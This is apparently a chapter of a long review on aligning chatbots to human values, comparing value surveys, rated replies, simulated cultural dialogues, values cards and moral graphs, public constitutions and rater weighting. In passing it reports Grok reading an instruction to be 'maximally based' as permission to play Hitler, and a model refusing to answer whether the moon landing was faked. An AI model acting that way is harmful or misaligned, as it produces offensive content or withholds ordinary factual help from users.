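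The formula also compares each reply on its own with the whole target. If the target includes security, a bread recipe scores higher with a warning about hot ovens, whether or not the user needs one. Under Schwartz's theory, a person who values security highly would be expected to act on it when it is relevant. The error may matter little for questions about hitmen but would matter in ordinary conversation.

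The labels have improved since the first version of *Value FULCRA* (2023), which had 5,000 replies and only a preliminary attempt at training. In that version, GPT-4's labels under different prompts were about as consistent as the human annotators' labels, at around 0.72 for the ten values. The annotators agreed with each other much more when they corrected GPT-4's labels than when they labelled from scratch. GPT-4's suggestions may have helped them see something they had missed, or they may have just accepted the same suggestions. Song and colleagues later avoided this problem by basing their tags on people's own value profiles.

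### Different people see different values

Five labels from one model show how much its answer depends on the prompt, but not whether people would agree with it. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement among people. They recruited 1,079 Americans, trained them in Schwartz's nineteen values and gave each 30 posts from X, formerly Twitter. The raters scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. They rated 5,211 posts in total, with a median of six raters per post.

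One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. All of its raters saw concern for other people in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble when judging others.

Such disagreement was typical. The table shows how well one rater's ranking of the values in a post correlated with other rankings of the same post.

| One rater compared with | Average rank correlation |
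|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| One other rater | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the posts people agreed about most | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to that rater | 0.334 |

The correlation measure understates how much people agree. If two raters each see a single value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is slightly below zero, although they agree that the other seventeen are absent. Posts in which neither rater sees any values drop out of the calculation, even though the raters agree perfectly. A rater's score for a value differed from the other raters' average by 1.11 points on the seven-point scale. The difference was largest for humility and caring (both 1.62) and smallest for personal security (0.41), perhaps partly because raters seldom saw personal security in a post and mostly gave it 0.

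Caring is one of the two parts of benevolence, so the value that matters most in the loan example is among those people find hardest to agree on. Raters also seemed to project their own values onto the posts. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement and both kinds of security, how strongly raters held a value predicted how much of it they saw.

A label such as "benevolence: +1" therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. If six raters split evenly over whether a reply is caring, an average label describes a reading that none of them holds, and a majority vote, once the tie is broken, ignores three of them. ValueNet's filter would drop the reply. FULCRA's procedure would flag it only if GPT-4's labels were inconsistent. In each case, a developer who trains a chatbot towards "more benevolence" makes it more benevolent by the standards of whoever determined the labels.

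Epstein and colleagues propose personalised labels. Each rater answers 25 further questions about posts that people had disagreed about in a pilot study, and a statistical model uses the answers to adjust GPT-4o's predictions to that rater. As the last row of the table shows, the adjusted predictions matched individual raters' labels better than other people's labels did. A developer could use this method to find out what Ana regards as caring before rewarding a chatbot for it. Answering 25 questions takes little effort, but the study covered only Americans and only social media posts. Longer texts, such as advice given in reply to a specific request, might leave less room for interpretation.

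### Dialogues between simulated people

Labels and verdicts describe behaviour, but a model can also learn from examples of people interacting, much as children learn customs from the adults around them. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) apply this idea in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*. In their method, CLCA, language models act out the interactions.

GPT-4 adapts social situations to a culture, so that a bar in London might become a teahouse in Suzhou. Each situation has two characters with a name, age, sex and occupation, and each character has a goal that the other doesn't know. Llama 3.1 70B writes both characters' lines, guided by a short description of the culture. GPT-4 then discards poor dialogues, leaving between 69 (Japan) and 143 (Britain) per culture.

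Finally, a model writes down the intention behind each turn and, where it seems relevant, the custom that explains it. In one dialogue, a 35-year-old security guard in a Chinese shopping centre tells a 45-year-old tourist where the toilets are and offers to take him there. According to the note on this turn, the guard is showing the respect that Chinese culture expects towards an older person. Nothing in the guard's words is specifically Chinese, so almost all the cultural information is in the note.

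Smaller models then learn through an adapter to continue the dialogues, playing each character in turn, and to state the intention behind a given utterance. The dialogues give a model much more text to learn from than ratings do, including examples of how to open a request, decline an offer or end a conversation.

To test the training, seven models answered 44 World Values Survey questions on social values and norms in the role of 1,000 real respondents from each of Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico. In Llama 3.1 8B, training reduced the KL divergence from the human answers from 0.601 to 0.511 and raised the share of individual answers it got right from 31.6 to 39.7 per cent. The divergence fell by between 0.005 and 0.043 in five other models. It rose slightly in Qwen2.5 7B, which had started closest to the human answers, at 0.482, and remained closer to them than the trained Llama.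 When the models answered in the countries' languages, Qwen2.5 7B improved slightly too.

Any training changes a model's answers somewhat, so Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych also trained Llama 3.1 8B on other material:

| Training material | KL divergence | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6 |
| Conversations about mathematics | 0.582 | 32.6 |
| Role-played conversations about facts of the culture | 0.613 | 31.5 |
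| Social dialogues only | 0.570 | 34.5 |
| Intentions only | 0.604 | 31.2 |
| Social dialogues and intentions | 0.511 | 39.7 |

The conversations about mathematics produced about a fifth of the full reduction in divergence, and the social dialogues alone produced about a third. Most of the reduction came only when the models learned the dialogues together with the notes on what they meant. Facts about food and festivals did not help. Dialogues will therefore probably not help much without an explanation of why the people in them behave as they do.

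In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, training on ratings changed judgments about conduct. Here, training on examples of conduct changed survey answers, although the examples contained no survey questions. Together, the results suggest that a model's survey answers and its other behaviour depend partly on the same internal mechanisms, even though the two often differ.

But the survey is a weak test of CLCA, which teaches models to converse. Nobody from the five countries judged the trained models' conversations. The survey also influenced the dialogues, because the descriptions that guided the role-play come from a map of cultures that political scientists draw from answers to the World Values Survey. The descriptions called Mexico "moderately traditional", for example, and gave Germany the strongest rating for self-expression. Part of the gain may therefore come from survey findings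 that were already in the dialogues.

### The stereotype objection

When Llama 3.1 70B plays a Mexican, it draws on its training texts about Mexicans, many of which were presumably written by outsiders. The objection is that a smaller model trained on this output learns only the larger model's stereotypes.

Better survey scores don't answer the objection. A stereotype often exaggerates a real average, so a model that treats all Mexicans as traditional may match Mexican averages more closely than one that treats them as Californians. It could even predict more individual answers correctly, since guessing the most common answer is often right. Only people who know the culture can tell whether the dialogues are true to it.

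Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych asked people from each culture to rate five dialogues. Raters from China and Japan gave theirs up to 5 out of 5, while German, British and Mexican raters gave around 4. The notes about customs did less well. People from the culture found 92 per cent of them plausible for Japan, 75 per cent for China and only 61 per cent for Germany. Since these notes contributed so much to the gain, their errors matter more than those in the dialogues. Some raters also disagreed sharply about the same material, with one calling it excellent and another calling it impossible for the culture. One rater pointed out that they could speak only for their own region.

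The automatic filter cannot replace these raters. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), GPT-4.1 rated generated dialogues nearly perfect for how fully and correctly they conveyed the characters' backgrounds. Human raters found the dialogues acceptable overall but scored those about investment noticeably lower. On individual dialogues, the human raters agreed with one another barely more than would be expected by chance.

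A much larger study, of stories rather than dialogues, supports the objection more strongly. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had six models write 540 stories set in India and asked 108 people from 71 regions to mark everything that misrepresented their culture. The readers found at least one fault in 88 per cent of the stories, and more than five per story on average. In an earlier round, one reader objected to a story that presented khakhra, a crisp Gujarati snack usually bought ready to eat, as a freshly cooked breakfast. The faults include factual, logical and language errors as well as clichés, so the share of stories containing stereotypes may be lower than 88 per cent. Faults were more common in stories written in Indian languages than in English, and in stories set on the edges of cities.

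Bhagat and colleagues then wrote questions based on these errors. On average, the models answered 77 per cent of them correctly in English and 60 per cent in Indian languages. A model could correctly answer a question about khakhra and still describe it wrongly in a story. This is a problem for any method that relies on a model to write its own training examples, because the examples may contain errors that the model would not make when asked directly. Asking the model afterwards about each custom in a dialogue might catch some of these errors, at least in English.

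Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) report a more favourable result in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*. They had a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, write 1,264 scenarios for China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia, starting from norms that people had supplied. People from these cultures judged 96 of a sample of 100 scenarios plausible and 90 free of stereotypes. Most of the scenarios they objected to concerned the roles of Japanese women. With a sample this size, the true share with stereotypes could be from about 5 to 18 per cent.

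These figures are consistent with those for India. Short scenarios built on norms from people leave a model less room for error than whole stories do, and the Indian readers were looking for every fault. Still, the comparison suggests that developers should get the norms from people and use the model only to elaborate on them.

Checking scenarios one at a time can also miss a stereotype. A single scene in which a Japanese wife defers to her husband may be plausible, but if none of two hundred scenes shows a Japanese wife arguing, a model trained on them can learn that Japanese wives never argue. To find this bias, a developer has to examine the whole collection. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) does something similar by comparing the cultural details in generated stories with a list of stereotypes that people from each region have rated for offensiveness.

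Liu, Reichart and Korhonen use their scenarios differently from CLCA. A small model tries to get something from a character, who grants it only if the model follows an unexplained custom. A second model scores the small model's conduct as −1, 0 or 1. In the more successful version, the small model then writes down what it has learned, such as presenting a business card with both hands, and reads its notes before the next similar meeting, while its weights stay the same. The notes generally helped models follow the customs, including in some new situations. The score still comes from a language model, so the notes may contain that model's errors. But a Japanese reader could find and delete the mistakes in the notes, which nobody can do with an adapter's weights.

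## Interviews, reasons and written principles

When Ana scored the four replies about the loan, she gave the reason that she had already decided and needed help putting her decision into words. Her scores apply only to those replies, but her reason would also help a chatbot answer someone who has decided to leave a job or end a friendship. Some researchers collect such reasons directly, by interviewing people or by asking them to write principles for an AI to follow.

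### From a slogan to a values card

Moral Graph Elicitation, an interview method by Klingefjord and colleagues, starts with a difficult request that someone might send to a chatbot. In their trial, each participant chose one of three: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. An interviewing chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked the participant what an AI should consider when answering the chosen request.

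People often begin with a slogan or a rule, such as "Abortion is murder". The interviewer can then ask what good the rule protects, when the participant last lived by it, or whom she admires for doing so. After any of these questions, the interviewer can ask what the participant, or the person she admires, paid attention to when making the choice.

The interviewer asks about attention because Klingefjord and colleagues define values narrowly. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they count a criterion for choosing as a value only if it is not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open and may also want one that suits an intimate conversation, but only the wish for intimacy reflects what she cherishes. The chatbot leaves out purely practical criteria and lists the rest on a values card with a title and a short summary. The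 participant can edit the card until she is satisfied. In the trial, 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card.

A single word can produce several cards. Klingefjord and colleagues show three that might all come from people who say they value honesty:

| Card | What the person attends to, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Doubts about her own claim, and the line between fact and speculation |
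| Honest Exchange | Ways the listener could misunderstand her, and openings for the listener to reply |
| Embodied Authenticity | Whether her words feel true to her, even when saying them is risky |

All three people could rate honesty the same in a survey, but they would probably help with the loan differently. The first might admit that she doesn't know whether the sister would repay the money. The second would make sure the sister could not mistake the refusal for a "maybe", and the third might tell the sister that the request hurt.

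Ana and Ben have the same value profile. If both took the interview about the loan, they might produce these invented cards:

| Ana: "A clear no" | Ben: "Standing by family" |
|---|---|
| Signs that the user has already decided | What the sister stands to lose |
| Words that leave the sister in no doubt | A sum the user could afford never to see again |
| Help that does not involve money | Times when the sister helped the user |

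Ana's card supports helping the user refuse to lend, and Ben's supports urging the user to lend. Their survey ratings recorded how important benevolence is to each of them, while the cards also record what each thinks it requires in this case.

### Which card is wiser

A developer with both cards still has to decide between them. Klingefjord and colleagues reject voting and averaging, because values depend on people's circumstances and people learn better ones over time. In their method, GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who used to live by one card and now lives by another, and participants say whether that person has become wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value clarifies what really mattered in the old one, or balances it with something else that matters. Each judgement applies to one context, such as advising someone in distress. If most participants agree, the researchers draw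 an arrow from the old card to the new one. The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

To find the winning card for a context, they use PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. Each card passes part of its score along its arrows to the cards that people judged wiser. In a simplified form, where each card has at most one outgoing arrow:

score of a card = 1 + 0.85 × (sum of the scores of the cards it improves on)

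Suppose participants judge card C wiser than A and B, and card D wiser than C. A and B score 1 each, C scores 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.7, and D scores 1 + 0.85 × 2.7, or about 3.3. D scores highest even though participants directly judged it wiser than only one card, and judged C wiser than two.

Klingefjord and colleagues hope this will help the values of people with relevant experience rank higher. They found 60 conversations in which the participant had had or considered an abortion. The most common card from these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly when they counted only direct votes. The PageRank result is encouraging, but it covers only one card on one subject.

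PageRank can also spread mistakes. The 500 participants each judged three stories, and the final graph had 100 arrows, so each arrow rests on at most about 15 judgements on average. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make the change seem a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. A developer could check for this by giving other participants a story in which someone moves from the new card back to the old one. If they call that person wiser too, they are probably judging GPT-4's storytelling.

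### What the participants thought, and the missing model

The 500 participants, who were representative of Americans by age, sex and politics, took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct cards. Of these participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought their own card had a fair place in the graph, even if others hadn't judged it the wisest. People who began with strongly ideological statements felt as well represented by their cards as anyone else. The interviews also scored higher on all the questions relevant to legitimacy than two public consultations the researchers ran for comparison on Polis, a website where participants vote on one another's statements.

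These results concern the interview and the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues had not trained a model on the graph, so it was unknown whether such a model's replies would also represent the participants. The closest they came was when one of them talked to GPT-4 about a child who refuses his medication, while a program supplied relevant cards from the graph. They also described how training could work. For each message, the developer would identify the context, retrieve the wisest card for it, and have people or a language model rate possible replies by the card's criteria. Those ratings could then serve as preference data.

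Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman developed the method at the Meaning Alignment Institute, which later listed fine-tuning an open model on a large synthetic moral graph among its funded projects. The institute's *WiseLLama-8B* is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with example replies and DPO on synthetic conversations about value-laden subjects. It shows that developers can turn an explicit account of values into training examples. But synthetic conversations cannot show whether a model trained on Ana's card would write replies that Ana endorses. Testing that would require interviewing people, training a model on their cards and returning to the same people with the model's replies, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues did with rated conversations.

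### Six criteria applied to surveys

Klingefjord and colleagues propose six criteria for an alignment target. The first three in the table concern how well the target steers a model, and the last three concern whether the public could accept it. All six apply equally well to survey answers.

| Criterion | What it requires | How survey answers do |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | Clear guidance in a particular situation | Poorly, since the same ratings fit opposite replies |
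| Generalisable | Guidance in situations the participants never considered | Unevenly, since transfer depends on the value and the wording |
| Scalable | Wiser values as more people take part | Poorly, since more respondents only make the averages more precise |
| Robust | Resistance to outsiders who want to sway the result | Fairly well with random samples, less well for opinions that follow the news |
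| Legitimate | Recognition and endorsement by the people affected | Partly, since samples are broad but respondents were describing themselves |
| Auditable | A visible path from people's input to a model's reply | Partly, since anyone can read the ratings but not how the model interprets them |

Surveys do better on the political criteria than on steering. A random sample of all residents is harder to pack with supporters of one cause than a panel of people who sign up for paid studies, which is what Klingefjord and colleagues used. The scalability criterion also depends on the assumption that some values are wiser than others and that a crowd can tell which, whereas a pollster can find out what people value without assuming this.

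Meeting one criterion can make another harder to meet. To test whether cards generalise, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants cards from all three requests and asked which would be wise to apply to their own request. People chose cards from the other requests about as often (38.3 per cent) as cards from the same one (38.2 per cent). This may mean that the cards transfer well, but the program tended to select cards similar to the participant's own. A card that applies equally well to an abortion, unfinished homework and a riot also may not give very specific guidance on any of them.

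### Two hours of talk against a questionnaire

A values card condenses a short conversation about one request. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recorded far more about each person and compared it directly with survey answers. Their AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on society and improvising follow-up questions. The transcripts average 6,491 words.

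The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money, such as one in which they decided how to divide a sum with another player. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview, so the study also measures how consistently people answer the same questions. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 imitated each participant using different information about that person in its prompt. Accuracy in the survey column is the share of the model's answers that matched the participant's. Error in the games is the average distance from the participant's choices on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

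| Information about the person | Survey accuracy (%) | Personality (correlation) | Games (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

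Predictions from demographic facts were hardly more accurate than always choosing the sample's most common answer, which was right 59.3 per cent of the time. The interview and the survey answers each closed almost half the gap between the accuracy of those predictions and people's own consistency. *InterviewSim* (2026) correctly cites this research as evidence that interviews work much better than demographic prompts, but the research doesn't show that interviews work better than questionnaires.

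The test favours the questionnaire because survey answers were used to predict other survey answers, even though Park and colleagues kept the target questions out of the prompt and removed 27 that overlapped with the interview. The interview still matched the questionnaire, partly because people mention relevant facts without being asked. For example, someone who says she is a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

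The interview was better at predicting answers about work, religion, class and wellbeing, and the survey answers were better at predicting attitudes, which explains why using both added about three points. The questionnaires took less time, a median of 55 minutes, but a developer could probably shorten the interview. A random fifth of each transcript still gave 67.1 per cent, which preserved about three quarters of the full interview's gain over demographic facts.

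Neither source helped predict people's choices in the games. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and no prompt did noticeably better. Simulations that used survey answers tracked individual differences in the games less closely than those that used only demographic facts. The model tended to choose whatever would earn the most money, but people often did not. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Questionnaires share this problem because they are also self-reports. However, five games are a narrow test of conduct, and dividing money with another player is quite different from refusing a sister.

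These simulations used the interviews without training a model. Park and colleagues also trained adapters for Qwen3.5 27B on some participants' data and tested them on other participants. When the prompt included interviews and survey answers, training raised accuracy on the General Social Survey from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent. A trained version given only demographic facts reached 62.2 per cent, so training on other people's answers did not make up for knowing little about the individual. In the games, the trained models predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

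The study compares two ways of predicting what a person will say about herself. It doesn't test which would make a chatbot a better adviser, and it doesn't isolate people's reasons from the other things they said. When a language model reduced the transcripts to factual bullet points, accuracy fell only to 68.7 per cent. A developer could compare the sources for alignment by building one chatbot from Ana's interview and another from her questionnaire, then having her judge their replies to her own requests without telling her which chatbot wrote each one.

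Interviews would also be harder to publish than survey data. Participants talked about their families and sometimes about arrests, and Park and colleagues have not released the transcripts. The public therefore could not check a target made from them. *InterviewSim* uses interviews that are already public, which avoids this problem and the cost of new interviews ($60 a person in Park and colleagues' study, including the questionnaires and games). However, the people in public interviews are unlikely to be typical of a population.

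### Principles from a thousand Americans

Written principles can be public from the start. In constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, known as a constitution. A language model then picks the reply in each pair that better fits a principle such as "choose the response that is most respectful". The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, much as other developers train on choices made by people.

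In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to write the constitution. They recruited 1,002 Americans who had at least heard of generative AI and had them use a version of Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave. Participants could add their own statements after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive proposals.

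The voting was itself a kind of survey, with fixed answer options. But the statements were about an AI's behaviour, and participants could write new ones.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues tried to limit that. A program sorted participants into groups who voted alike, which here produced two groups, and then scored each statement:

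consensus = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Suppose group 1 has 70 per cent of the participants. If 98 per cent of group 1 and 40 per cent of group 2 support a statement, 81 per cent of all participants support it. But the statement's consensus score is 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.39, well below the effective threshold of about 0.72. A minority can therefore block a principle, but only if it is large enough to form its own group.

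Huang and colleagues turned the most widely accepted statements into principles. They trained one model on these principles and another, in otherwise the same way, on the constitution that Anthropic was using for Claude at the time. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid.

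The two models performed almost equally well in knowledge and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. People who talked to both noticed little difference. The largest gap in their ratings corresponds to choosing one model over the other about 53% of the time.

The public's principles also changed how the model answered opinion polls. Its answers were two to three points less representative of Americans than the other model's, for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the principles about impartiality, which made the model decline more often to give an opinion. People may hold strong opinions and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics, but a value survey misses that wish unless it includes a question about it. A developer who judged the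 two models by their survey answers would have concluded that consulting Americans had made the model slightly less representative of them.

The study gives only limited evidence that the model followed its constitution. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on public principles explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. However, the researchers had designed such questions to bring out differences, and they had no direct measure of whether a model obeyed each principle. According to *C3AI* (2025), earlier work on constitutional AI had not established whether models obeyed each principle either.

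### Are principles as vague as survey items?

Principles can be vague. Participants in these consultations proposed that an AI should "be fun" and "always do the right thing", and Klingefjord and colleagues point out that one of the public principles is to choose the reply with "the most good qualities". Such principles give a model no more guidance than a high rating for benevolence does.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to written principles in general, including the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas without the answers. The instruction doesn't settle which, so the model's interpretation may vary from one time to the next. If the developer adds "but be safe" after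 something goes wrong, the new instruction may interact with the old one in unforeseen ways. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* gives an example from a deployed chatbot, Grok, which interpreted an instruction to be "maximally based" as permission to play Hitler.

The comparison with surveys is fair for principles like these, but a developer can make a principle more specific. Ana might propose this one:

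"If a user has made a decision about her own money and asks for help carrying it out, help her. Raise a concern only if she may have overlooked something serious, because she knows her circumstances better than you do."

The developer can use this principle to choose between the two replies about the loan and, unlike Ana's rating of benevolence, can amend it in response to an objection. Ben might say that "something serious" should include the sister losing her home. The developer could then amend the principle and ask both Ana and Ben to judge the new replies.

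Some evidence suggests that the extra detail matters. *C3AI* summarises work by Kundu and colleagues, who found that a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make a model fairly harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour. A vague principle may therefore be adequate when most people agree on what it forbids, but it is less useful for the loan, where two well-meaning people disagree about what kindness requires.

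More detail also creates more conflicts. Huang and colleagues included each public principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model. A principle about respecting users' decisions and another about protecting vulnerable people could both apply to the sister's request, and the constitution would have no rule for which should prevail. Moral graphs are meant to solve this by attaching each judgement to a context, although a model still has to recognise the context.

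Edelman and colleagues want more structure than plain text provides, so they propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values are right. A developer could require, for instance, that a value be part of living well, that it come from a real choice or practice, or that it improve on an earlier value in a way people can explain. Values cards are their main working example. Such rules would help keep out slogans and passing tastes, but Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

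A model has to interpret the text of a values card. The "Embodied Authenticity" card, for example, includes an instruction to notice bodily sensations of openness or constriction. A person can do that before speaking to her sister, but a chatbot has no body to consult. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise the general problem, which is that they asked people which values they would use themselves and then proposed giving those values to a machine. The developer would have to decide what the card means for a chatbot, perhaps that it should help the user find words she can say sincerely, and then ask the person who wrote the card whether she meant that.

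## Using surveys together with richer data

A values card or a rated conversation can show what one person wants from a chatbot, but not how many people in their country want the same. Developers can use a survey to estimate how many do, at least for the values it asks about, and use richer data to learn what those values mean in a conversation.

### What surveys offer

A probability sample lets a statistician calculate how far the result is likely to be from the true figure. The World Values Survey's target in South Korea is 1,200 respondents, which gives a share near 50 per cent a margin of error of about 2.8 points if the sample is a simple random one. Nobody can calculate such a margin for PRISM's raters, because they signed up for paid work online, and recruiting more of them would not make it possible.

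Survey researchers test their questions, translate them and repeat them for years. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), for example, compares language models with Europeans using the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, from 2023 and 2024, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. Rated conversations are harder to compare over time because the models that write the replies keep changing.

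The data are also cheap for developers, since somebody else has paid for the interviews. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey has 93,728 respondents in 64 countries, according to Czolgowski and Iyasele. But its answers are now several years old, and the data have gaps. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) included only countries with data on all ten questions behind a well-known map of cultures, which left 88, compared with 107 in an earlier study with a looser rule.

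### Correcting an unrepresentative pool of raters

Suppose 60 per cent of a developer's raters put security above self-direction, but a survey finds that only 40 per cent of the population do. The two groups also prefer different replies:

| Group | Share of raters | Share of population | Weight | Prefer reply A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security first | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 70% |
| Self-direction first | 40% | 60% | 1.50 | 30% |

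The weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. Support for A is then

before weighting: 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 54%

after weighting: 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 46%

The majority now favours reply B, although no rater has changed their mind. In training, the developer multiplies the loss on each rater's choices by that rater's weight.

Weighting is valid only if the raters in each group prefer A as often as people in that group of the population do. If only half of all security-minded people would choose A, but those who sign up for online work choose it more often, true support would be 38 per cent while weighting would still give 46. The error would not be visible in the ratings. Weighting also has little effect unless the groups differ in what they prefer. If 52 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other chose A, weighting would change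 the total by less than a point.

To use values as weights, the developer must ask raters the survey's questions. This is practical, since Song and colleagues' raters completed the 21-portrait PVQ. But that questionnaire measures individuals imprecisely. If it put one person in five in the wrong group, both among the raters and in the population, weighting would lower support for A only to 51 per cent. Weighting also makes the result less precise, because it relies more heavily on fewer people. By a standard formula, 100 raters with the weights in the table give a result about as precise as 86 unweighted raters would.

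In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested weighting in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets. They invented two equally common types of annotator, one more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive. One training set had six labels per tweet from the more tolerant type and three from the other, and they corrected the imbalance by including each of the three twice. A model trained on the corrected set estimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a balanced set. Without the correction, the error grew as the two types became more different.

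The correction had little effect on the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no labels. For hate speech, which was rarer, it helped only on tweets that people disagreed about. The simulation also made all annotators of one type behave alike, which guaranteed that the assumption behind weighting would hold.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* weights real raters, the participants in PRISM, to reflect American population shares for seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. A lottery chooses panels of 145 raters that roughly match these shares, and each rater's weight is their chance of selection. GPT-5.2 then judged the trained models' answers to 3,000 questions based on the principles that Huang, Liao and colleagues had collected from the American public.

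The model trained on weighted ratings beat the one trained on all ratings without weights in 52.0 per cent of comparisons. This small gain may not come from better representation, because the weighted version also kept raters from counting for more because they had supplied many comparisons.

A model trained on a single panel from the lottery did much better, winning 61.8 per cent of comparisons against the unweighted model. But the paper proves that panel training and weighting have the same objective when averaged over all possible panels, so representation alone doesn't readily explain why the panel did so much better. The researchers drew only one panel for the main comparison, and another might have produced a worse model. The panel model was also trained on each comparison in its data about ten times as often as the other models were, though shorter training didn't change the order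 of the models.

The paper acknowledges that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in PRISM's American sample, so a Briton of matching age and religion could stand in for an American. Weighting raters by their value profiles would address this more directly, if the profiles predict which replies people prefer.

### Looking up similar respondents

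A developer can also give a model survey answers to read when it replies, without changing its weights. *ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) uses a language model to summarise each World Values Survey respondent's values in one paragraph and their demographic details in another. For a new person, the system finds the 100 respondents with the most similar demographic details, and a second program narrows these to three. The model reads the value summaries of these three before answering as the new person would.

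They tested this on six other surveys, from Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Information given to the model | GPT-4o mini (%) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| The person's demographic details | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| Demographic details and values of three similar people | 62.0 | 59.8 |

Retrieval helped both models, but the test was easy. Seo and colleagues reduced every answer to the lower or upper half of its scale, so random guessing would be right half the time. On the Latin American survey, GPT-4o mini with retrieval reached only 50.3 per cent. Giving the models ten people's values instead of three slightly lowered average accuracy for both.

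The system matches people by demographics, so Ana would get the values of three people of similar age, education and religion, even if she didn't share those values. In one of the paper's examples, the respondents retrieved for a 63-year-old American Protestant include one with progressive politics and one who prefers moderation. Seo and colleagues see this variety as protection against stereotypes, but the model still has to select which respondent's values to use.

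Retrieval makes a model easier to audit than training on surveys does. A developer can see which respondents' summaries the model retrieved, and can replace them when a new wave of the survey appears.

### Personas built from values

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) builds personas from respondents' values instead of their nationality or age. Each persona consists of short descriptions, one for each answer a real respondent gave to the World Values Survey questions behind the cultural map. A model then answers other questions as that person. Averaging the probabilities over a sample of a country's respondents gives a prediction for the country.

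Across twelve models and ten countries, these personas in most cases predicted average answers better than prompts that gave a country or demographic details. The largest gains were for countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. Descriptions in words also worked better than a list of the respondent's survey answers. Adding nationality to the value personas made only a modest difference, so the descriptions seem to have conveyed much of what the model would otherwise have inferred from the country.

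The personas' answers were still much less varied than people's. The usual remedy is to flatten the probabilities, but this can also change the average answer. Abels and colleagues correct for this with the formula

new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(β × number of the option)

where p is the old probability, a T above 1 flattens the distribution, and β restores the original average. In an invented example with T = 2, β is about −0.2:

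| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Flattened | 19% | 55% | 17% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Flattened with the average restored | 24% | 56% | 14% | 6% | 2.0 |

They chose T for each question using only the other questions, and the corrected predictions were much closer to the variety of human answers. However, a developer could not apply this correction to a chatbot's advice, because a written reply has no numbered options.

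Both *ValuesRAG* and the value personas succeeded only at predicting survey answers. Abels and colleagues leave open whether their method would work for open-ended replies or behaviour. A developer could test this by having personas choose between the two replies about the loan, then asking the survey respondents they are based on to make the same choice.

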